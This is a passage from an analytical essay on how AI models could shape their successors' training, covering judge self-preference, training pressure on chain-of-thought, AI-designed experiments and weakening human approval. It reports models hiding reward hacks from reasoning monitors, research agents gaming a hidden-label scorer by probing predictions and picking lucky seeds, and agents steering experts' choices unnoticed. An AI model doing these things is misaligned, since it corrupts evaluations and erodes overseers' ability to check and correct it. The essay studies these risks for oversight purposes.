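*Preference Leakage* (2025), by Dawei Li and colleagues, studies a case closer to the relation between a model and its successor. The researchers trained small "student" models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the larger models as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the student trained on its own answers. On a measure of this bias, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored about 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero, so the bias is not universal.

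The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, although a simple classifier could tell the students apart. The judges apparently responded to similarities in style or content without being able to identify the source. The effect was weaker when the judge and the student's teacher were different models from the same family.

More recent work has corrected some of the early claims. A model's preference for its own answer is a fault only if the other answer is at least as good, and a strong model's answer is often better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. They found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But these models still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

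Dani Roytburg and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that a judge that can't solve a question may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. They compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose another model's. Only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison.

If the remaining bias carries over to rewards, it would pull each successor towards the model that judges it. In the inheritance model, that would raise *r*, the share of a deviation that passes to the next generation. But these studies compared answers from different models, whereas in reinforcement learning all the candidates usually come from the successor. A judge can favour its own style only if some of those answers are closer to that style than others. We can't tell from measurements of self-preference alone whether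 the candidates differ too little for the bias to matter, or whether thousands of rounds would magnify a small difference.

Using a judge from another family of models should reduce this pull, but it would introduce the other family's leanings. Another remedy is to penalise unwanted habits as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tests a method called Dynalize, which keeps a growing list of penalties for such habits during training. In a clinical counselling task, the average number of listed habits per reply almost tripled when nothing penalised them. Under Dynalize, a habit grew in the same way until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it. The method therefore helps with habits that a person or a model can describe, much like adding a check for wordiness to a developer's test.

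### When the error is human

A reward can also select for unwanted behavior for reasons other than a judge model's bias. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but the share of its reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

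This was a small run and not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, even as it wrote about hacking much less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

The 61% would have been misleading on its own, because someone who only searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the model was hacking more. For a rough calculation, suppose the hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would have been 126, about 46 silent and 80 open.

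The pressure on the model's reasoning selected against mentioning hacks, which probably nobody wanted. The same pressure from a person, a fixed rule or another model would have had the same effect. Ordinary engineering can therefore produce unintended selection too, so its presence isn't enough to show a change of kind. Supporting the selection view would require evidence that the result depends on which model did the choosing.

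Anthropic put similar pressure on reasoning by mistake, in models that it went on to use. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses the disclosure in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). It speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

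This sort of error is fairly easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward program receives. If 8% of them contain the reasoning, the sample will almost certainly include one. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and a sample of 100 would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching it. A better test for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in a large number of episodes and see whether the reward changes. Like Wheeler's check on compilers, this test works because there is a correct result to compare against, which is missing when a judge interprets friendliness.

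It is unclear how much harm these accidents did. Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but Redwood Research's best guess is that the accidents weren't the main reason. It also warns that the effects could outlast the error. If developers use an affected model's reasoning as starting examples for a later model, the later model could learn to leave out the same things. In the inheritance model, the original bug is part of *b*, the new deviation that each generation adds, and the reused examples contribute to *r*.

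## When models design experiments and choose research directions

Developers make many of their decisions about a successor's data and rewards by experimenting on small trial models. Whoever designs those experiments therefore influences both the data and the rewards, and also determines which options go untried.

### Three levels of research work

A developer who wants to improve the next model can hand over more or less of the research:

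| Work | Instruction to the model | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Running a specified experiment | Train one small model with 20% code in its data and another with 30%, and report both mathematics scores | How to get both runs working |
| Designing experiments for a given goal | Find a change to the data that raises the mathematics score | What to try, how to test it and when to stop |
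| Choosing the goal | Work out what would most improve the next model | Whether mathematics is worth working on at all |

A model that only runs a specified experiment has little room to influence its successor, unless it misreports the results. Direction-setting, which covers both designing experiments and choosing goals, gives it more. If the model designs the experiments, they leave out any change it doesn't think of, so no one can compare that change with the others. If it chooses the goal, it also decides what counts as an improvement.

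By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when it had to choose goals.

### Running experiments

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. The estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 46%, twice the March figure. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

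Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents, as OpenAI cautioned. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring tasks from one in five to two in five, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any agent improving.

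The two kinds of task also differ in how much an agent's leanings could affect the successor. Code for running a finished model mostly changes the model's speed and cost, so the leanings of the agent writing it can have little effect. An agent that watches a training run has to decide which oddities to report, and researchers may stop or restart the run based on its reports. Agents therefore do well at a task where their judgement could affect the successor, although many of the problems are presumably crashes that any monitor would report.

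People still step in often. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. The company nevertheless said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

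### An open problem with a score

Anthropic's speed test lets the model choose its method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, left much more to the model. It gave Claude the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

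The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It labelled which of two chat answers people would prefer, and it made many mistakes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the student, had to learn the task from these labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

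Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that recovers 23% of the gap is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% is right 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they had recovered 97%.

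The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' versions. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would also put in only about 112 hours. Still, the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. At $22 per agent-hour, a company could afford to repeat such a search many times.

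The agents also tried to game the score. The scoring program hid the correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. For the five examples they were least sure about, they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score went up. If it did, the new prediction was right. They also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. In a separate coding task, where the models were supposed to judge whether a program was correct, the agents ran the program instead.

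Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game, and they recommend testing any idea from such agents on entirely separate data.

On separate data, the results were mixed. The agents' best idea also worked for judging mathematics and code. Another idea worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect their attempt was at fault, since they had tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences.

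A later Anthropic project had better results. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misaligned behaviour and found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so weak transfer is not a general limit on AI-designed experiments. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The project also matters for inheritance because Claude was designing training that changes how honest a model is, which affects a successor much more directly than making its training faster.

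### What the agents tried when nobody steered them

In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the problem, wrote the scoring rule, and gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction to start from. In a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

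Wen and colleagues measured how varied the agents' ideas were by sorting them into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the mix. Eight agents working on eight different families would score 3 bits, and eight agents all working on the same family would score 0. The mix stayed varied when the agents had assigned directions but collapsed when they didn't.

This is direct evidence that a model can favor some research directions when it chooses experiments. The agents could read each other's findings on a forum, so some of the crowding may have been imitation. But when the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas before any experiments began, and so before there were findings to imitate, the list was also heavily skewed towards self-training and a few other directions.

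The same evidence shows that a vague human instruction was enough to correct the leaning and spread the agents out. But agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no set procedure, partly because the sequence rushed them into full experiments before they had run a small test of the underlying idea. At least in this project, people helped most by choosing where the agents started and letting them decide the steps.

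### Judging the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a method. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these smaller decisions. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. From these, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course.

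Various Claude models saw a researcher's session up to a certain point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so many alternatives would have been better. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If we take 64% and 20% at face value, Claude would win more than half the time overall only if researchers' choices left room for improvement more than about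 two-thirds of the time.

The second test also shows that the judge didn't automatically favour Claude's suggestions, though it could still have been slightly biased towards them. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same 129 moments. Even so, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, measures skill at designing a whole series of experiments. The model under test receives a fixed research problem, designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. The same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so a model can't score well just by being good at programming. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks of the kind that leading AI companies work on.

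P-Zero tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, measuring how much computing power their experiments needed to reach an expert's score. A model that needed half as much as the expert got a multiplier of 2. The paper found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every 3 months since.

The recent doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Over ten months, the figure would grow about 10-fold if it doubled every 3 months, 4-fold at the slow end of the interval, and almost 60-fold at the fast end. Even the slow end is much faster than the earlier trend, which would have given about 1.6-fold growth.

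TasteVal treats two designs as equally good if they reach the same score with the same computing power, whatever else they do to the model. It is therefore good evidence that AI is improving at designing experiments, but it can't show whether models tend to choose designs that give their successors particular traits.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, mainly to estimate how much AI had sped up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

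Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

METR's conclusion also leaves out many ways AI could influence model development. An experiment that Claude designed and a person then adjusted would not count as fully autonomous, and a hundred small improvements might not include a highly significant one. Either could still pass Claude's leanings on to the next model. The finding is good evidence that AI can't yet replace the people who do the most important work, but much weaker evidence about how much AI's choices already affect the result.

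### Choosing the goal

People at OpenAI still set the research goals, but its researchers gave mixed accounts of where the ideas come from. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers the company interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

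Choosing a research direction requires judging which ideas are worth the time, which is a different skill from coming up with them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, producing a benchmark of 92 pairs. The researchers would agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error on Fable's score is about five points, so its advantage over guessing is somewhat uncertain.

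*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with whole research communities. It gave the models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely the proposals matched what the same communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches.

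Both benchmarks score models on how closely they agree with people. A model that disagreed with the researchers because it had spotted a better project would lose points, so the scores are an imperfect measure of how good the models' choices are. They are better evidence that the choices differ from people's. If a company let a model choose between safety proposals, it would get a noticeably different research programme from the one its own staff would choose, and nobody yet knows whether it would be better.

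How much this matters depends on how much of a successor's character comes from choosing goals. Anthropic discusses the objection that people still do the most important part. It replies that big new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

Anthropic makes this argument about speed, but it also applies to the choice of research directions. If most progress comes from a long series of fixes, most of the choices that affect a successor model are about how to reach a goal someone has already set.

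### When two designs reach the same score

The way a model reaches a goal can change the successor model whenever the goal leaves open something that people would care about if they noticed it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to raise a model's score on a science test from 60% to 70%. The test has 100 questions and gives one point for each correct answer, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. The agent can find two designs that work. One rewards the model for always attempting an answer. The other trains the model on more worked solutions. The numbers here are invented:

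| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Successor rewarded for always answering | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Successor trained on worked solutions | 70 | 12 | 18 |

The model that always answers now guesses at the 20 questions it used to decline, and gets half of them right. The other model has learned some science. Both score 70%, but the one that always answers gives users wrong answers two and a half times as often. The choice of design determined how willing the successor would be to guess, without the developer ever deciding that.

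A perfectly obedient selector would have chosen between the two designs at random, and the successor would then give 21 wrong answers on average. If the agent instead picks the guessing design 80% of the time, the average rises to 26.4, and the extra 5.4 wrong answers are the effect of AI-shaped selection.

This can happen even if the agent has no preference about guessing. It may just tend to try changing the reward before changing the data, and stop when it reaches the target. Wen and colleagues' agents had a roughly similar habit of repeatedly returning to self-training.

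One such choice might not matter much, but a development programme contains many. Suppose there are 20 projects, each with two equally good designs, where one raises some trait by one unit and the other lowers it by one unit, and these effects add up. If an agent chooses at random, the total will be around zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 units. If it picks the upward design 80% of the time, the total will be about 12 units.

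If the agent picks the upward design only 60% of the time, the expected total is 4 units, which could easily be luck. The expected shift would reach twice the standard deviation only after about 100 projects. A slight leaning is therefore most likely to show up in the many small decisions about experiments and would be very hard to detect in the few large decisions about goals, even though each of these may have a much bigger effect.

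In Wen and colleagues' project, one method recovered 78% of the gap by keeping all the training examples and revising their labels, while another recovered 75% by discarding half of the examples. Both produced a model that predicts which chat answers people prefer, as a reward model does. Two such models could be almost equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, one might favour long answers and the other cautious ones. The published scores don't show whether these two models made different mistakes. If they did, a developer who used one to supply rewards would pass its mistakes on to a successor.

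Human researchers also have habits and have to fill gaps in their instructions. As with raters, the habits of nine researchers would probably cancel out more than those of nine copies of Claude, but nobody ran that comparison.

### Tightening the goal

In the science example, the developer can fix the problem by deducting a point for every wrong answer, even without knowing that the agent has any habits. The starting model and the successor that always answers then both score 40, so that successor no longer counts as an improvement. The successor that learned from worked solutions scores 58.

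A tight enough goal could even protect traits that nobody measures from the agent's leanings. Suppose 1,000 possible designs reach the target and each further requirement rules out half of the remaining ones. After ten requirements, only about one design is left, so the agent has no choice to make and its leanings can't affect the outcome. Wen and colleagues think alignment research is moving in this direction, with its main bottleneck shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. That would leave people with a large and important job.

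The calculation assumes a fixed list of designs, but an agent that designs experiments also writes the list. If a new requirement rules out the designs it prefers, it can look for others that meet the requirement, and these may still differ in everything the requirements don't cover. This is roughly what happened when Wen and colleagues patched their scoring system, where each patch stopped a known trick and the agents found others.

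A new requirement can also leave a new gap. Under the stricter science test, a very cautious model that answered 62 questions correctly, got 2 wrong and declined to guess on 36 would score 60. It would beat the model that scored 58, despite answering fewer questions correctly. The developer could lower the penalty for mistakes, but would first have to decide how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong answer. People may not know what they think about that until they see a model that strikes the wrong balance.

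Someone has to notice a trait, such as wordiness, before adding it to the test. Even then, testing whether a model gives honest advice that the user doesn't want to hear is much harder than testing for wrong answers. Tightening the goal works best when people already know a successor's likely faults.

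## Who decides when AI proposes and humans approve

Leading AI companies say people still set the overall direction of research and make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The public evidence mostly supports this. According to *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, METR assessed agents inside four leading companies and saw no sign that any company was leaving its research agenda or budget to them. Pistillo and colleagues, who worry much more than most about companies handing development over to AI, also conclude that decision-making is the part companies have handed over least. They add that it is unclear which decisions will stay with people. Anthropic, for example, is considering a rule requiring people to approve "certain decisions" but hasn't named them.

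How much this supports the tool view depends on what approval involves. An approver may understand the options and be ready to choose differently, or may accept the only proposal they had time to read.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal and an agent, called the "boss" and "subordinate" here because "agent" can also mean an AI system.

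The two are looking for a project. Some of the possible projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss studies the options and learns what they are all worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- The boss is informed and picks the project the boss likes best. This has probability *E*.
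- Only the subordinate is informed. The subordinate proposes a favourite, and the boss accepts it because their interests overlap enough to make it better than nothing. This has probability (1 − *E*)*e*.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

Suppose *e* is 0.9. If *E* is also 0.9, the subordinate effectively decides with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If *E* is 0.1, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The boss's right to decide and the subordinate's knowledge are the same in both cases, but the subordinate has nine times as much real authority when the boss knows less.

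The boss may also have good reasons to know less. Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth *B*, and the subordinate's favourite is equally good for the boss with probability *α* and otherwise worth nothing. Before counting the effort of studying the options, the boss expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Raising *E* therefore improves the boss's prospects at a rate of *B*(1 − *αe*), so the boss gains less by checking as the subordinate gets better. If *α* is 0.9, the rate falls from 0.55*B* when *e* is 0.5 to 0.19*B* when *e* is 0.9.

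If this carries over to AI, better models would gain real authority both because they know more and because people reasonably check them less. Nobody has to be lazy or deceived for this to happen. Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates gain real authority when their boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent, and both conditions are common at AI companies.

In the model, the boss learns about the options independently of the subordinate. An approver who reads only the AI's summary of its own proposal isn't informed in this sense, however carefully they read it.

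### What a shortlist settles

Even a well-informed approver usually chooses from options they did not select. For example, a model might cut 100 possible experiments to 3, from which a researcher picks one.

We can measure this narrowing in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one option from 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. When the AI cuts 100 options to 3, it makes log₂(100/3), or about 5.1 bits, of that choice. This is about three-quarters of the total, and it happens before the researcher sees any options. The researcher's pick from the remaining three accounts for the other 1.6 bits.

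This measure can mislead in either direction. If the three experiments barely differ, perhaps because they test the same method at slightly different settings, the researcher's choice hardly matters and the model has in effect made the decision. If the other 97 experiments were hopeless, the model did a lot of work but had no influence of its own, because any competent selector following the researcher's instructions would have produced the same shortlist.

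Counting the bits in a decision also doesn't measure its importance. A decision to release a model or hold it back is a single bit, but it may matter more than a hundred shortlists. Still, a yes-or-no decision gives executives little control over a successor's character. They can stop a model that gives reckless advice, but they will probably release one that is only wordier or more willing to guess than they would have liked.

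A researcher can regain a lot of influence by rejecting the whole shortlist or asking for a different kind of option. In the weak-to-strong project, the researchers spread Claude's experiments across many more methods just by giving it loosely described starting points. They could do this because they knew there were other methods to try.

### The coin-toss experiment

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. In the paper behind that article, *Who's Aligned to Whom* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

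Each participant analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to expand or end an advice service for its members. The board wanted to see a gain in productivity of about 3–4%. Participants worked with Claude's coding agent and had to make four analytical choices along the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
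|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Those that joined the service | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

Both options were defensible in every case. For each participant and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and another toss did the same for the final recommendation. The participants didn't know this. The agent was told to argue honestly for its side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was also told to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

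The participants' analytical choices matched the coin tosses 86% of the time, compared with the roughly half expected if the agent had had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its leaning shifted participants' answers by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (*p* = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. Still, it suggests that earlier steps can largely settle the final decision even when a person makes it freely.

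The participants' accounts revealed little of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. So a company can't learn how much control its approvers have just by asking them.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument. But a coin flip determined which option the agent argued for. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

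The study also gives the tool view some support. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 50 participants with a group who worked without AI. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median times were 90 and 65 minutes respectively. However, the group without AI had only 11 members, who had apparently chosen to work that way, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The two groups may therefore have differed from the start. A real benefit would still be compatible with the loss of control, because an agent can improve an analysis and also decide which of two good analyses someone ends up with.

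The 86% may not apply directly to AI companies, because the study used only one task with synthetic data, and the researchers had told the agent to take a side. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Researchers at AI companies know their own field and are affected by the results, so they would probably follow an agent less often. However, IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect in the study, although 50 participants are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

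In another way, the coin tosses made the agent's influence look less worrying than it would be in practice. Random leanings cancel out across participants, but a model's real ones may not. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical choices. About 6% (1 in 16) would arrive at any given combination. If they all worked with an agent that always had the same leanings, and followed it 86% of the time, independently on each choice, about 55% (0.86⁴) would arrive at the agent's combination. A manager might take that much agreement as strong evidence that the analysts were right.

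Some people check an AI's proposals before approving them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI tool. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but more often broke the task into parts and checked what the tool produced. So people can stay informed, but doing so takes time they could have spent producing more.

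### How much people look at

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of sessions, so it has to be estimated. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. People review about 50 of those sessions a week, or between one in a million and one in two million.

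These figures are rough, and the Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. The figures also leave out ordinary supervision, such as engineers reading an agent's code before merging it, which presumably involves far more checking than safety reviewers do. We therefore can't infer *E* for any particular decision from the percentages, since a company could have a tiny review rate and still examine its biggest decisions closely.

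Even a much higher rate might not reveal AI-shaped selection. The monitors look for harmful or suspicious behaviour, and preferring one defensible option to another is not suspicious. KIberblick makes the same point about software reviews, noting that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice such a preference because it isn't a mistake.

Ordinary supervision is also under strain. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Anthropic quotes one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely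 look at raw code anymore". They also found that people in leading open-source AI projects write fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grows.

Approvers may also become less able to judge the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding and debugging code. If newcomers learn that way, the next generation of approvers may start with a lower *E* than today's approvers, who learned by doing the work.

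### Why waiting for people gets more expensive

Suppose agents work on a project for ten hours and then wait two hours for a person to approve it. Skipping the approval would cut the total from 12 hours to 10, making the project 1.2 times as fast. If better agents did the same work in half an hour, skipping the approval would cut the total from 2.5 hours to 0.5, making the project five times as fast. The approval would still take two hours, but the agents could do the work of four more projects in that time.

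In the faster version, the project spends 80% of its time waiting. Anthropic has reported a similar figure for real work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Wilmers and colleagues' finding that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation therefore brings a larger speed-up than the last, and that competition makes it hard for a company to hold back from automating further.

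An idle session doesn't necessarily delay a project, though. Someone with five sessions open, each waiting 80% of the time, has one agent at work on average. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the Anthropic paper doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. One session could achieve the fivefold gain if it never had to wait, but a company would gain less if it lacked the chips to run all the extra experiments.

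A company can reduce the waiting without abolishing approval. It can ask for approval less often, on larger pieces of work, or ask people to approve faster. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 20 proposals but only 12 minutes on each of 200. The company's rules stay the same because a human still signs every proposal, but *E* has probably dropped a great deal.

Better tools could offset some of this. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees now spend time building ways to see what their agents are doing. A reviewer may learn more from 12 minutes with a good summary or chart than from two hours of reading code. How much a summary helps depends partly on who chose its contents. If another copy of the same model chose them, it may leave out the same alternatives the first copy did.

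### Executives and their staff

Defenders of the tool view can reply that every large organisation works like this. A chief executive approves a new factory without checking the engineering calculations or visiting the twenty sites that staff rejected, and hardly anyone would conclude that the staff run the company.

Much of this reply holds up. Aghion and Tirole's model is about people, and the boss in it accepts proposals because they usually serve the boss's interests. Executives also choose their staff, set the criteria and can examine any proposal closely. A subordinate who knows this has a reason to make proposals that would survive a close look, so an executive can keep a good deal of control while checking only a few.

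People also influenced each other's judgement without noticing long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents false listing prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, were swayed as much as undergraduates, but they largely denied it, whereas the students admitted it. The coin-toss experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident colleague might have had much the same effect as Claude.

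In some ways, a developer has more control over an AI model than a manager has over an employee. A developer can have the model propose the same project a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts and under opposite instructions, and measure how its proposals change. The developer can also retrain the model.

The comparison with an executive works less well here because copies of one model share the same leanings, while an executive's advisers usually have different training and interests. A finance director, for example, may point out what the engineers left out. Herdağdelen and colleagues, quoted by Wright, warn that if experts everywhere defer to a few models, "the same bias would shape many results at once".

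Human approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the work. An executive who approves a factory without checking the calculations relies on an engineer who has checked them, but if an engineer at an AI company approves code without reading it, possibly no person has checked it. On the automation scale that Anthropic uses, AI can "lead" a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues note that this doesn't require the person to understand the work, and they call approval without comprehension "meaningless".

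Someone who can't follow a training method can still test the resulting model on fresh problems and reject it if it does badly. This may be all the control a developer needs when results are easy to check, but it offers much less protection against a trait that nobody thought to test for.

The largest difference is that approving a new data mix or reward changes the model that will draw up the next shortlist, while approving a new factory doesn't change the character of the people who will propose the next one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *α*, the overlap between the boss's interests and the subordinate's, is fixed. In model development, it could rise or fall with each proposal that people accept. Human organisations have a weaker version of this, since managers often hire people who resemble them.

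Approval is therefore one of the corrections that determine *r*, the share of a deviation that passes to the next model. Approvers lower *r* if they notice that every proposal relies on the same method and ask for a different one, but not if they accept each proposal because nothing is wrong with it. Companies could find out which kind of approver they have by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones, or by auditing whether staff understand what they approved. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test of its human reviewers.

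## Thresholds based on speed and share of work

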